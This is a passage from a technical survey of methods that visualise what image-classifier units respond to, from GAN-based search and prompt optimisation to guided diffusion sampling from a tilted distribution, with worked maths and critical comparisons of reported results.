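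The pictures for many dog classes showed patches of fur instead of a dog with four legs. In a further experiment, the researchers took five classes with this kind of problem, moved the photographs that show the whole object in a standard view into new classes, and retrained the network. The pictures for the new classes showed complete school buses and standing terriers. Only 2% of the original school bus photographs had shown such a view, compared with 49% for the brambling, a bird whose pictures were already good before the change. This is good evidence that pictures of class outputs reflect the photographs used to train those outputs.

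### Weak transfer and low diversity

The same generator worked well for an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 types of place. It produced less sharp pictures for a video classifier with a heavily modified architecture. Its pictures for GoogLeNet were worse than those for CaffeNet, and those for a 50-layer ResNet were worse still, even though all three networks were trained on ImageNet.

The researchers point out that greater depth may simply make the gradient harder to follow. CaffeNet also has an advantage because the code is a list of its own activations two layers before the class scores, so the search can adjust numbers that CaffeNet already uses to recognise objects. When the target is a neuron in another network, the search still has to adjust CaffeNet's activations. Training a new generator for every network would avoid this, but it would take a lot of computation.

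For units inside CaffeNet, DGN-AM produced pictures that mostly agreed with those from multifaceted visualisation, but it didn't need to start from averages of photographs. The exceptions were faces of people and animals, which came out badly. In a network trained on places, DGN-AM showed that a unit for television screens also responds to people on television.

Nguyen and colleagues, three of whom developed DGN-AM, write in their survey that its images have limited diversity and resemble the nine photographs that activate a unit most. Activating two units at once adds some variety. If the method only maximised the sum of their activations, the easier unit would dominate, so it also penalises the difference between them. Combining "American lobster" with "candles" produced images of people eating lobster, an aspect of what the lobster output responds to that the usual images did not show.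 A later method from the same group adds noise at each step and learns which codes are realistic, so it is closer to sampling than to search.

In DGN-AM, the researchers searched for images that would make a captioning network write "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. This result led them to erase the bird from a real photograph, and the network still described a bird. The synthetic images alone might have reflected the generator's difficulty with birds, but the edited photograph makes that explanation unlikely.

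### A generator that makes only faces

ImageNet covers a thousand kinds of thing, so its generator can draw a wide range of images. Szabó, Katona and colleagues (2020), in *Visualizing Transfer Learning*, used a much narrower one. They retrained InceptionV1 to recognise 40 attributes in photographs of celebrities' faces, and visualised channels near its output with StyleGAN2, a GAN that generates realistic faces. Their objective is

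$$w^* = \arg\max_w \; s(G(w)) - \lambda\,\|w - \hat w\|^2$$

where $w$ is StyleGAN2's code and $\hat w$ is the average code. The search starts from $\hat w$, and the penalty pulls it back towards typical faces. With a small $\lambda$, the faces looked like caricatures with exaggerated features.

The researchers compared the faces with pictures of the same channels made with the Fourier method. The two kinds of picture often seemed to show the same imaginary person, which is reassuring because the Fourier method uses no model of faces. But some features that appeared in run after run, such as the person's gender, turned out to be artefacts of the optimisation. Repeating the search is therefore a poor check, especially as every run starts from the same code and differs only in the generator's random noise.

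Limiting the search to faces makes sense for channels that respond to complete faces, as these seemed to. For a channel that responds to stripes, the search might find nothing better than a face with wrinkles or combed hair. The picture would be realistic but would probably suggest the wrong explanation, with no sign that an image the generator can't produce would activate the channel more strongly.

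### DiG-IN: optimising the inputs of a diffusion model

Text-to-image diffusion models cover far more subjects than either of these generators. *DiG-IN* uses Stable Diffusion, which removes noise from a compressed version of the image in steps, then expands the result into pixels. CLIP's text encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers that guide each step. The model predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt's encoding and once with a "null" encoding that stands for no prompt, and exaggerates the difference to strengthen the prompt's effect.

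With a sampler that adds no new noise along the way, the image depends only on these encodings and the starting noise. DiG-IN optimises all of them, using separate encodings for each step:

$$\max_{z_T,\,(C_t),\,(\varnothing_t)} \; s\Bigl(\mathcal{D}\bigl(z_0(z_T, (C_t), (\varnothing_t))\bigr)\Bigr)$$

Here $z_T$ is the starting noise, $C_t$ and $\varnothing_t$ are the prompt and null encodings at step $t$, $z_0$ is the final compressed image, and $\mathcal{D}$ expands it into pixels. Computing the gradient requires backpropagating through the entire denoising process. Storing all the intermediate results would take too much memory, so the method recalculates them as needed.

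The search also needs a sensible starting prompt. A vision-language model lists the objects in the five training photographs that activate the neuron most, and Stable Diffusion makes eight images of each object. The object whose images activate the neuron most on average becomes the starting prompt. Because this prompt depends on retrieved photographs, DiG-IN has some of the weaknesses of retrieval if the photographs share a misleading object.

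For two of the neurons that respond to types of water, the best starting word was "water". Images generated from that word activated the neurons much less than the best training photographs did, but the optimised images activated them more than any training photograph. The paper presents this as a strength. However, it also means that the images exceed the range of activations seen in training, however realistic they look. The method shows only one pattern per neuron and is not designed to find them all.

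### Neuron counterfactuals

DiG-IN can also start from a real photograph. It first finds starting noise and null encodings that reproduce the photograph almost exactly. It then raises or lowers a neuron's activation, while a penalty discourages changes to the main object. The result, called a neuron counterfactual, shows what would have to change in the surroundings for the neuron to respond differently.

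The paper applies this to neurons that people had labelled as spurious, meaning that they affect a class score but respond to something other than the object. Raising the activation of one such neuron for "fiddler crab" added sand around the crab, and lowering it removed the sand. A neuron for "prairie chicken" did the same with dry grass. In both cases the classifier's confidence changed sharply, although the animals hardly changed. These pictures are easier to interpret than those in the previous section because the reader can compare them with the original photograph.

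A small test measured how much of each neuron's response came from outside the object. The share was 77% to 86% for four spurious neurons and 31% to 50% for four neurons that people had linked to the objects themselves. The penalty pushes the search to change the background, which inflates both sets of figures. But it applies equally to both sets, so the gap between them probably reflects a real difference.

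The paper's user study tested a related technique that changes a photograph's class, so it provides little evidence about the images generated for neurons. Thirty people compared the results with those of an older diffusion method. They rated 76.0% of DiG-IN's images realistic, against 40.4% of the older method's, and preferred DiG-IN in 59.5% of comparisons and the older method in 18.1%.

A stronger result comes from generating images that one classifier assigns to a class and another does not. In these images, a CLIP-based classifier labelled spoons on wooden tables as "wooden spoon" and waffles as "waffle iron". The researchers then found real photographs of the same things, and the classifier made the same mistakes. The generated images therefore led to correct predictions about photographs, although the predictions concerned class outputs rather than inner neurons.

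### DiffExplainer: a prompt made of numbers

DiG-IN tailors the starting noise to a single image. Pennisi, Bellitto and colleagues (2024), in *Diffexplainer*, search instead for a prompt that works with any starting noise. Their prompt can contain ordinary words such as "the shape of", but at least one position holds a list of adjustable numbers in place of a word. This is a soft prompt, and it need not match any word in the language. The objective is

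$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[s(G(z, t))\bigr]$$

where $t$ is the prompt and $z$ is the starting noise. The method draws new noise at every step. With fixed noise, the prompt would fit that one image and produce little of interest from any other. A fast diffusion model that needs fewer than ten steps keeps the calculation manageable.

Pennisi and colleagues argue that a text-to-image model can reveal unexpected patterns that a GAN would miss, because a GAN can only reproduce the kinds of image it learned from. A diffusion model is also limited by its training set, but that set is much larger. For the "padlock" output of an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the method produced a wood pattern with no padlock.

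They use such cases to find spurious neurons automatically. For each class, they visualise the five most important neurons in the layer before the class scores, with an added term that keeps the class score high. A segmentation model then looks for the class object in ten generated images. If the object covers too small a share of the pixels on average, they label the neuron spurious. They tested this on 90 ImageNet classes, divided into equal groups by how many of the five neurons people had labelled spurious, from none to all five. The rule is fairly crude, because a small object may cover few pixels even when the neuron responds to it, and the segmentation model may miss an object that the diffusion model draws badly.

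### DEXTER: a prompt made of words

A soft prompt gives images but no readable description. *DEXTER* restricts the search to real words. It uses BERT, a language model that fills in blanks, to complete a sentence such as "a picture of a" followed by one or more blanks. Adjustable numbers placed before the sentence influence which words BERT chooses. Stable Diffusion generates an image from the chosen words, and the gradient of the activation flows back through the image and the words to the adjustable numbers.

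Choosing a word is a discrete step that normally blocks the gradient, so DEXTER uses a standard approximation (the Gumbel-softmax) to let the gradient through. The signal was still too weak to train on reliably, so DEXTER also records which word has given the best average activation in each blank and trains BERT's output towards that word.

The researchers tested the prompts on 30 classes, making 100 images of each and counting how many activated the intended class output. People had judged the important features to be spurious in half of the classes, while in the rest the features belonged to the object.

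| Source of the prompt | Spurious classes | Object classes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 | 64.7 |
| Description from ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 | 59.9 |
| Captions of DiffExplainer's images | 33.2 | 47.7 | 39.8 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 | 75.4 |

DEXTER has the highest average, but for the object classes it hardly improves on the class name. It helps where the classifier relies on something that the name does not mention, which is also where an explanation is most useful. The DiffExplainer row measures captions derived from that method's results rather than its soft prompts, so the captions may have lost some of the information. Without the extra training signal, DEXTER's average fell to 11.8.

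In a study, 100 people compared generated images with heatmaps of what the classifier's neurons respond to. They more often chose DEXTER for similarity in meaning or context, and DiffExplainer for similarity in shape, texture or colour. They also reported seeing no similarity less often with DEXTER. DEXTER scored 0.94 and DiffExplainer 0.89 on an automatic measure of image quality, but this measure does not assess faithfulness. Finding a prompt takes about ten minutes per class.

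### LINE: asking a language model for ideas

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, dispense with gradients altogether. Their method keeps a scoreboard of words and the average activation of images made from each. It starts with ten ImageNet class names, five that activate the neuron most and five chosen at random. It then works as follows:

1. The language model Llama 3.1 8B reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
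2. The image model Stable Diffusion XL makes five pictures of it, with varied camera angles and lighting.
3. The network under study processes the pictures, and the average activation becomes the concept's score.
4. After ten rounds, the language model proposes a broader concept that covers the best three, which the method scores in the same way.

For one neuron, the starting words included "pool table" and "dumbbell". The language model then suggested "weightlifting", which scored higher, while the broader concept "table-based exercise" scored lower. Across all the networks tested, the highest-scoring label came from the language model for about 25% of neurons and from the starting vocabulary for the rest.

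Zaigrajew and colleagues compared LINE with three other methods of naming neurons, using 100 neurons from each of six networks. The main test generates images from each label and measures how often they activate the neuron more than control images do. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LINE averaged 0.95 and the next best method averaged 0.84. However, the test uses the same image model as LINE. When they gave LINE a different one, its scores fell but stayed above those of the other methods.

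Another test needs no generated images. It measures the correlation between a neuron's activation and how well each photograph in a dataset matches the label, as judged by another network. LINE again came first, but with an average correlation of only about 0.047, against 0.041 for the next method. Some of this weakness is inevitable, since most photographs are unrelated to any one label. Even so, a good score on generated images does not mean that a label explains most of a neuron's behaviour on photographs.

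On the neurons that DiffExplainer and DEXTER had targeted, LINE's images produced higher activations on average than DEXTER's, but often lower activations than DiffExplainer's. Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute DiffExplainer's advantage to visual artefacts that gradient-based optimisation can exploit. Optimising a soft prompt can evidently cause some of the same problems as optimising pixels, even when a diffusion model makes the image.

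### Details that the unit does not need

In an image made by optimising pixels, most of the visible content is there because it raised the activation. A generator can also add content because it was common in the training images. Suppose that a unit responds only to the handle of a lawn mower. The search finds a code that produces a mower, and the generator adds a lawn because the mowers in its training photographs stood on grass. The lawn does not lower the activation, so the search does not remove it.

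*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* uses the same example to argue the opposite. A photograph of a mower on grass leaves it unclear whether the neuron responds to the grass, and the paper suggests that grass in a synthetic image makes such a response more likely. That would be a fair inference if grass appeared only when it increased the neuron's activation, but the generator can add grass even when it doesn't. In their later survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful prior makes misleading pictures more likely, because a detail could come from the prior, the network or both.

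If anything, penalties on unusual codes make this worse, because they pull everything the unit ignores towards what is typical. The gender of the StyleGAN2 faces may have a slightly different cause. Changing one number in a code often changes several things in the image, so a search for longer hair, for example, could also change the apparent gender.

Diffusion models add details of their own. The pictures that DiG-IN made for one neuron have the malformed hands and feet typical of Stable Diffusion. In LINE, the style changed with the image model, and FLUX gave every concept a cinematic look. A viewer can easily discount an odd hand, but nothing about a well-drawn lawn shows that the image model added it.

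Repeating the search with a different generator would reveal details that only one generator adds, but both may have learned to put mowers on grass. Editing the image is a more direct test. Zaigrajew and colleagues used an image-editing model to remove the object named by LINE's label from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the neuron's activation almost to zero. The same method could remove the lawn from a generated picture to show whether the unit responds to the lawn. The editing model sometimes fails to remove the object or damages the rest of the image, so a single edit may not be conclusive.

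### What a prompt cannot express

Methods that search for a prompt, such as DiffExplainer, DEXTER and LINE, are also limited because the unit can influence the image only through the prompt. Zhou and colleagues, who later tested DiffExplainer and DEXTER on DINOv3 features, call this an information bottleneck. If two units have the same best prompt, the method produces the same kinds of picture for both, however differently they respond to photographs.

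Averaging over starting noise makes the problem worse for fine patterns. Imagine a unit that responds to stripes within 10 degrees of a particular angle. No short phrase fixes the angle precisely, so suppose that the prompt "stripes" produces every angle equally often. The unit responds to only 20 of the 180 possible degrees, so one image in nine activates it, and the prompt's average score is a ninth of what it would be if every image had the right angle. The prompt "furry animals" might then score higher than "stripes" by activating the unit weakly but more often. A class output for "volcano" is not affected in this way, because almost any picture of a volcano activates it.

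Soft prompts are less restrictive than words, but they still pass through a text encoder trained on captions, which rarely mention the exact angle of a stripe. DiG-IN partly avoids this limit by also adjusting the starting noise, which can determine where things appear and at what angle. The benefit is visible in its water neurons, which the word "water" activated only weakly. However, its published examples come from the last layer before the class scores, where neurons tend to respond to things that have names.

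Even in that layer, a verbal label can fail to describe what a neuron responds to. Zaigrajew and colleagues list the labels that DEXTER and LINE gave to the five most important neurons for "daisy" in an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

| Neuron | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|
| 1105 | flower | sulphur-crested cockatoo |
| 120 | daisy | ground beetle |
| 298 | daisy | spiny |
| 595 | daisy | daisy |
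| 859 | daisy | tick spider |

They say that the two methods agree strongly for classes like this, but only one of the five labels matches. DEXTER's labels barely distinguish the neurons from one another. LINE's labels distinguish them better, but are hard to take literally. The cockatoo has a fan of narrow yellow feathers on its head, which perhaps looks enough like petals to activate the neuron. If so, the picture is more informative than the label, which will mislead anyone who reads it alone.

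LINE's results also depend on its starting vocabulary. For one neuron linked to "bathing cap", LINE produced the label "graduation attire" and images that gave relatively low activations. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that the neuron is hard to describe and that the ImageNet names on the starting scoreboard were unrelated to it, so LINE never found what it responds to. Medical and satellite images pose a similar problem, because general language and image models may lack enough knowledge of them.

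The best evidence against this limit comes from LINE's tests on earlier layers, which respond mostly to colours and textures. Its labels scored above 0.8 on average in every layer tested, including the earliest. But the score only measures whether images made from the label activate the neuron more than control images do. The label "swimming pool" could score well for a neuron that responds to a certain shade of blue, but it would explain very little about how the neuron responds to photographs without a pool.

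## Sampling from a generative prior guided by the unit's activation

DGN-AM and the prompt methods use an image generator to search for the code or prompt that activates the unit most. A sampler instead draws images at random, with probabilities that depend on how natural each image is and how strongly it activates the unit. Each run gives a different image, so the visualisation is a varied set of images.

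The highest-scoring image can be very different from a typical sample, even if search and sampling use the same formula to score images. If a biased coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but almost every actual sequence has about 60 heads. A search would return the sequence of 100 heads, while a sampler would almost always return one with about 60. An image consists of far more than 100 numbers, so an image that is optimal in every detail can be just as unusual.

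### Deriving the tilted distribution

With $m$ as the required average activation, the problem that Zhou and colleagues set themselves is

$$\min_q \; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{q}[s(x)] \ge m$$

The solution is the tilted distribution

$$q_\beta(x) = \frac{p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}}{Z(\beta)}, \qquad Z(\beta) = \sum_x p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)}$$

where $Z(\beta)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta \ge 0$ is a number that depends on $m$.

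To see why, take any distribution $q$ and work out its divergence from $q_\beta$. Since $\log q_\beta(x) = \log p(x) + \beta s(x) - \log Z(\beta)$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,q_\beta) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] + \log Z(\beta)$$

A divergence is never negative. Therefore, for every $q$ that reaches the required activation,

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) \;\ge\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_q[s(x)] - \log Z(\beta) \;\ge\; \beta m - \log Z(\beta)$$

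No such distribution can be closer to $p$ than the value on the right. If we choose $\beta$ so that $q_\beta$ has an average activation of exactly $m$, then $q_\beta$ is the only such distribution that attains that value.

For example, suppose 90% of natural images do not activate a unit, 9% activate it to a level of 2 and 1% activate it to a level of 5. The table shows how tilting changes these shares.

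| β | Activation 0 | Activation 2 | Activation 5 | Average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.23 |
| 1 | 29.5% | 21.8% | 48.7% | 2.87 |
| 2 | 0.4% | 2.2% | 97.4% | 4.91 |

With $\beta$ at 1, the divergence from $p$ is about 1.76. Discarding the images that do not activate the unit would instead give a larger divergence (2.30) and a lower average activation (2.3).

### What β does

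When $\beta$ is zero, $q_\beta$ equals $p$ and the sampler returns random photographs. The average activation rises with $\beta$ at a rate equal to the variance of the activation among images drawn from $q_\beta$. Because the average never falls as $\beta$ increases, a researcher can find the right $\beta$ for a given $m$ by bisection.

As $\beta$ grows, the distribution concentrates on the images with the highest activation. Zhou and colleagues prove that on a finite dataset only the top image remains in the limit, so retrieval is the extreme case of tilting. A large $\beta$ is riskier with a generative model, which allows images outside any dataset and usually gives even very strange ones a tiny probability. The tilt multiplies this probability by $e^{\beta s(x)}$. When $\beta = 1$, an image whose activation is 20 higher than a photograph's can be 485 million times less probable under $p$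 and still have the same weight. The formula therefore does not guarantee natural images if the unit responds far more strongly to unnatural ones.

A large $\beta$ can also hide one of the things a unit responds to. If a unit has an activation of 10 for cat faces and 9 for car fronts, and the two are equally common, cars make up 27% of the cat and car pictures when $\beta$ is 1, but less than 1% when $\beta$ is 5.

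Images with the same activation keep their relative probabilities, whatever the value of $\beta$. If a unit responds only to the handle of a lawn mower, the samples should show a lawn about as often as photographs of mower handles do. Some samples would probably show a mower in a shed, and a viewer could then see that the unit does not need grass. A search might add grass every time. Sampling does not help distinguish features that nearly always appear together, such as faces and snouts.

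### Plug and Play Generative Networks

The successor to DGN-AM, which Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, call PPGN for short, is an early attempt to sample in this way. It changes an image in small steps:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \nabla \log p(x_t) + \epsilon_2 \nabla \log P_c(x_t) + N(0, \epsilon_3^2)$$

where $P_c$ is the classifier's probability for the chosen class. The first term moves the image towards more natural images in general, and the second towards the class. The third adds random noise, so that the process keeps exploring instead of settling on one picture. When $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ are equal, the target is the tilted distribution with $s(x) = \log P_c(x)$ and $\beta = 1$.

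Older methods correspond to particular settings of the three numbers. With only the second term, the update is plain gradient ascent, which produces fooling images. Adding a first term that pulls pixels towards grey gives gradient ascent with an L2 penalty. Neither method adds noise, so the results vary only with the starting image.

Earlier researchers got poor pictures from softmax probabilities. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a weak gradient, rather than the influence of other classes, may have been the cause. The gradient of $P_c$ contains $P_c$ itself as a factor, so it almost vanishes at the start of a search, when the probability is close to zero. The logarithm in the second term removes that factor.

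A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from its input, provides an estimate of the gradient of $\log p$ in the first term. If $R(x)$ is its output for image $x$ and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise used in training, then

$$\nabla \log p(x) \approx \frac{R(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

The network thus cleans an image by moving it in the direction that makes it more probable. Diffusion models use the same principle.

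With a denoiser for pixels, the images became blurry and changed only slightly over hundreds of steps. The researchers therefore worked instead with the 4,096-number codes that DGN-AM's generator takes as input. A separate denoiser for these codes gave results much like DGN-AM's. The best version needed no additional network, because it turned a code into an image with the generator, ran the image through AlexNet to get a new code, and used the difference between the two codes as the correction.

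### How far PPGN is from true sampling

In theory, this kind of process samples from the target distribution if the steps are small, the noise matches the step size, and an extra test rejects some steps. Nguyen and colleagues left out the test because it requires the value of $p(x)$. They also set the three multipliers separately because that worked better. Their final settings were $10^{-5}$ for the prior, 1 for the class and $10^{-17}$ for the noise.

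Noise of that size is so small that, in the 32-bit arithmetic common in such software, adding $10^{-17}$ to a number near 1 does not change it. The researchers say that the procedure needs some noise to count as sampling, but that this amount gave better and more diverse images than larger amounts.

The movement seems to come mainly from the prior term. Without it, the process kept returning the same planetarium. With a small prior term, it moved from one planetarium to another, and with a large one it drifted to generic images outside the class. One likely reason is that the gradient of $\log P_c$ shrinks once the classifier is nearly certain, so the prior term can then change the image. The images vary, but there is no reason to expect each kind to appear as often as it would under the tilted distribution.

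PPGN's images were much more varied than DGN-AM's. For "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, DGN-AM mostly drew close-ups against a green background, while PPGN's images looked more like a random selection of cardoon photographs. PPGN scored 0.23 on a measure of similarity between images of the same class, compared with 0.10 for real photographs. An independent classifier recognised 59.6% of PPGN's images and 76.1% of photographs.

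The researchers also used PPGN to visualise inner neurons, including one in AlexNet's fifth layer already known as a face detector. For this neuron, they generated 2,000 samples, kept those in which it was much more active than the other channels at its position, and displayed 400 of these at random. The samples included human faces from different angles, dog faces, masks and houses whose windows resemble eye sockets. A single optimised image would probably miss an unexpected trigger like the houses. Photographs of similar houses would be an easy way to test whether the neuron really responds to them.

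A learned prior did not always prevent unnatural images. When the researchers replaced the classifier with a captioning network, some images were unrecognisable but still scored highly for the requested caption.

### Energy-guided diffusion for biological neurons

To study what a biological neuron responds to, neuroscientists can train a network to predict its response to any image, then look for an image that maximises the prediction. *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images* (Pierzchlewicz, Willeke et al., 2023) uses a diffusion model to generate such images for neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque's visual system.

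A diffusion model's intermediate images are noisy until the last few steps, and a network trained on clean images may respond to them unpredictably. The usual remedy is to train the guiding network on noisy images too, which here would have required showing noisy images to monkeys and recording the neurons' responses. The method instead predicts the response from the diffusion model's current estimate of the clean image, so it works with existing networks.

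At each step, the researchers scaled the gradient of the response to length 1 and multiplied it by a fixed number. Smaller values gave more natural pictures, and larger values gave higher predicted responses. This number is a looser control than $\beta$, because the scaling removes how steeply the response rises. The researchers also kept only the best of three images for each neuron, so the method is partly a search.

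They compared it with gradient ascent on 90 neurons, using two kinds of predictive network. One was built on an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The other was trained only on the neural recordings and used attention to locate the part of the image each neuron responds to. The table gives the average predicted response.

| Network used to make the images | Network used to test them | Gradient ascent | Guided diffusion |
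|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Separately trained ResNet | 11.43 | 11.76 |
| ResNet | Attention | 5.51 | 6.53 |
| Attention | Separately trained attention | 7.59 | 10.56 |
| Attention | ResNet | 4.42 | 5.50 |

Every difference except the one in the first row is statistically significant. The tests on the other kind of network are the most informative, because an image that exploits the quirks of one network should not strongly activate the other. Guided diffusion does better on these tests, but its images still activate the other kind of network little more than half as strongly. Both kinds were trained on recordings of the same neurons, so agreement between them does not show that the images would excite the actual neurons. Guided diffusion was also faster, taking 46 seconds per image instead of 219.

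*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) applies a similar method to whole regions of the human visual cortex, and reports that human viewers confirmed what the images showed. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* uses unconstrained optimisation instead of a natural prior for the same kind of problem, because naturalistic constraints may make the images less faithful to the model. Engstrom and colleagues raise much the same objection to regularisers.

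### EnergyDPS step by step

Zhou and colleagues bring guided diffusion and the tilted distribution together in EnergyDPS, short for energy-guided diffusion posterior sampling. Their diffusion model learned from ImageNet and takes no text prompt, so the activation does not have to act through words. The method works as follows:

1. Start with an image $x_N$ of pure noise.
2. Use the diffusion model to estimate $u_i$, the direction in which the current noisy image $x_i$ becomes more probable.
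3. Estimate the clean image from it:

$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_i + (1 - \bar\alpha_i)\,u_i}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_i}}$$

where $\bar\alpha_i$ is close to 0 when the image is nearly all noise and close to 1 when it is nearly clean.

4. Take an ordinary denoising step, which combines $x_i$ with $\hat x_0$ and adds a little fresh noise. Call the result $x'_{i-1}$.
5. Run $\hat x_0$ through the network under study and compute the unit's activation $s(\hat x_0)$.
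6. Trace the gradient of that activation back to the noisy image and add it to the step:

$$x_{i-1} = x'_{i-1} + \zeta_i\,\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$$

where $\zeta_i$ is a step size.

7. Repeat from step 2 until no noise remains.

The gradient in step 6 passes through both the network under study and the diffusion model. Neither needs further training, so the same procedure works for any unit with a differentiable activation. This is useful for sparse autoencoders, which often have thousands of features.

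### Does EnergyDPS sample from the tilted distribution?

Zhou and colleagues say they prove that EnergyDPS samples faithfully from the tilted distribution under mild conditions. But their proof is about an ideal sampler that adds an exact correction to the diffusion model at every noise level, and EnergyDPS uses a different correction.

The exact correction has to account for every clean image that could lie behind the current noisy one:

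$$\nabla_{x_i} \log \mathbb{E}\bigl[e^{\beta s(x_0)} \,\big|\, x_i\bigr]$$

This average is intractable because it requires the unit's activation on a huge number of possible images at every step. EnergyDPS replaces it with a plug-in estimate, $\beta\,\nabla_{x_i} s(\hat x_0)$, which uses only the activation on $\hat x_0$, roughly the average of the possible clean images. Late in the process, the possible images are nearly identical, so the two corrections agree. Early on, $\hat x_0$ may be a blurry mixture that looks like none of them.

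Suppose that $\beta$ is 1, and that a noisy image has a 1% chance of becoming a picture that activates the unit at 10 and will otherwise become one that does not activate it. If a small change to the noise raises that chance to 2%, the logarithm in the exact formula rises from 5.40 to 6.09, a gain of 0.69. If the unit responds to a mixture of the two pictures in proportion to the activating picture's share, the plug-in value rises only from 0.1 to 0.2, so the exact gain is about seven times as large. When the chance rises from 50% to 51%, the exact value gains only 0.02, while the plug-in value still gains 0.1. In this example, the plug-in guidance is too weak when the activating picture is unlikely and too strong when it is likely. Real units do not respond to mixtures so simply, which makes the error hard to predict.

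Another option is to train a network to estimate the exact correction, as in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Training the guidance network took 500,000 steps in an experiment that only steered the colour of 256 × 256 pixel images. Each new unit or value of $\beta$ would need its own network. Zhou and colleagues reject this approach because it would take far too much computation, and accept an approximation that works for every unit.

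They also cap the activation. When it exceeds a chosen level $c$, they switch off the guidance for that step, which prevents occasional extreme activations from dominating. Even with an exact correction, the target would then be closer to

$$p(x)\,e^{\beta \min(s(x),\,c)}$$

which favours all images above the cap equally. The cap is sensible, since it removes the incentive to produce extreme activations. But as $\beta$ grows, this distribution approaches natural images with everything below $c$ removed. That is a hard cutoff, which the researchers criticise in retrieval and designed the tilted distribution to avoid.

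On an artificial problem in which each "image" is a point on a plane and the direction $u_i$ has an exact formula, EnergyDPS produced samples closer to $p$ than those from retrieval or regularised optimisation at the same average activation. This is encouraging, because the tilted distribution is the closest possible to $p$ at a given average activation. Comparing the samples directly with the tilted distribution, which is easy to compute in two dimensions, would be a stronger test. Even a close match would be weak evidence of accuracy on images with nearly 200,000 dimensions, where the plug-in estimate has much more to approximate.

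EnergyDPS is therefore best understood as a guided diffusion method that samples approximately from the tilted distribution. The $\beta$ in the code does not correspond exactly to the $\beta$ in the formula, so the unit's measured activation on the finished images is a better guide than $\beta$ to the strength of the tilt.

### Drift from the prior as guidance grows

Zhou and colleagues measured how much guidance changes the images generated for one SAE feature of DINOv3, which seems to respond to heart shapes. They generated 2,000 images without guidance as a reference and 2,000 more at each of three guidance strengths. They compared each set with the reference using the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), which measures how much two sets of images differ in an image classifier's features. They also compared a second unguided set with the reference to show how large the distance is by chance.

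| Images | Mean activation | KID from the unguided reference |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.001 | 0.32 |
| Weak guidance | 6.2 | 29.7 |
| Medium guidance | 10.3 | 49.5 |
| Strong guidance | 16.2 | 64.7 |

Even the weakest guidance moves the images about 90 times as far as chance does. The steady rise in distance is consistent with the researchers' theory, as they say, but a poor sampler would probably show a similar rise. The true tilted distribution also has to move away from $p$, because a set of pictures full of hearts should not resemble a random set of photographs.

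The unguided activation gives an idea of how far guidance has to move the distribution. If the feature were always either off or at 16.2, an average of 0.001 would mean that it was active in roughly one image in 13,000. A set containing only those images would have a KL divergence from $p$ of about 9.5, even if they were all ordinary photographs. KID and KL are different measures, so their values can't be compared directly. To separate the necessary drift from the artefacts, one could compare the guided images with real photographs that activate the feature equally strongly. The distances here are measured from the diffusion model's own images, so they leave out any difference between those images and real photographs.

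The subject of the pictures can also change with the strength of guidance. For another feature, images with low activations mostly showed green surfaces and tennis-court line markings, often with no clear ball. As the activation rose, a tennis ball appeared consistently and the surroundings became more varied. Someone who saw only the strongest images would call this a tennis-ball feature and miss the court. It is less certain that the feature responds to the court itself, since the diffusion model may draw courts because they go with tennis balls. Testing the feature on photographs of empty courts could settle this.

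Very different images can also activate a feature almost equally. When the researchers guided the sampler with both a feature's activation and a description of a great white shark, the activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7 while the match with the description rose from 4.2 to 40.8, and the pictures' content changed greatly. They conclude that adding a second goal changes what the visualisation explains. An activation of about 16 therefore leaves much of the picture undetermined, and in ordinary use the diffusion model fills in the rest.

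A larger set of samples would show more of this variety, but the researchers mostly display four images per feature. If one of a feature's meanings accounts for a tenth of the tilted distribution, four independent samples have a 66% chance of missing it. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 samples.

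## How each method distorts the natural image distribution

The images collected from many runs of one of these methods would approximate some distribution $q$, and comparing $q$ with the natural image distribution $p$ would show how the method distorts it. Zhou and colleagues analyse the methods this way. Retrieval gives $p$ with everything below a certain activation removed. Regularised gradient ascent searches for the single image that maximises $\exp(s(x) - \lambda R(x))$. Guided sampling approximates the tilted distribution.

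### Removing everything below a cutoff

A cutoff at $m$ keeps the natural images whose activation exceeds $m$, in their usual proportions:

$$q_m(x) = \frac{p(x)}{P(s > m)} \ \text{ if } s(x) > m, \qquad q_m(x) = 0 \ \text{ otherwise}$$

If every image has to activate the neuron above $m$, the closest distribution to $p$ in KL divergence is $p$ restricted to such images and renormalised. The tilted distribution is the closest if only the average activation has to reach a given level.

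Suppose that a unit's activations on natural images follow a standard normal curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A cutoff at 3 keeps 0.135% of images, and their average activation is 3.28. Each of them becomes about 741 times as probable as before, so the divergence is log 741, or 6.61 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Tilting multiplies the curve by $e^{\beta s}$, which moves it to the right without changing its shape:

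$$e^{-s^2/2}\, e^{\beta s} \propto e^{-(s-\beta)^2/2}$$

The new average is $\beta$ and the divergence is $\beta^2/2$. The table compares the cutoff with a tilt that has the same average.

| | Cutoff at 3 | Tilt, β = 3.28 |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 3.28 | 3.28 |
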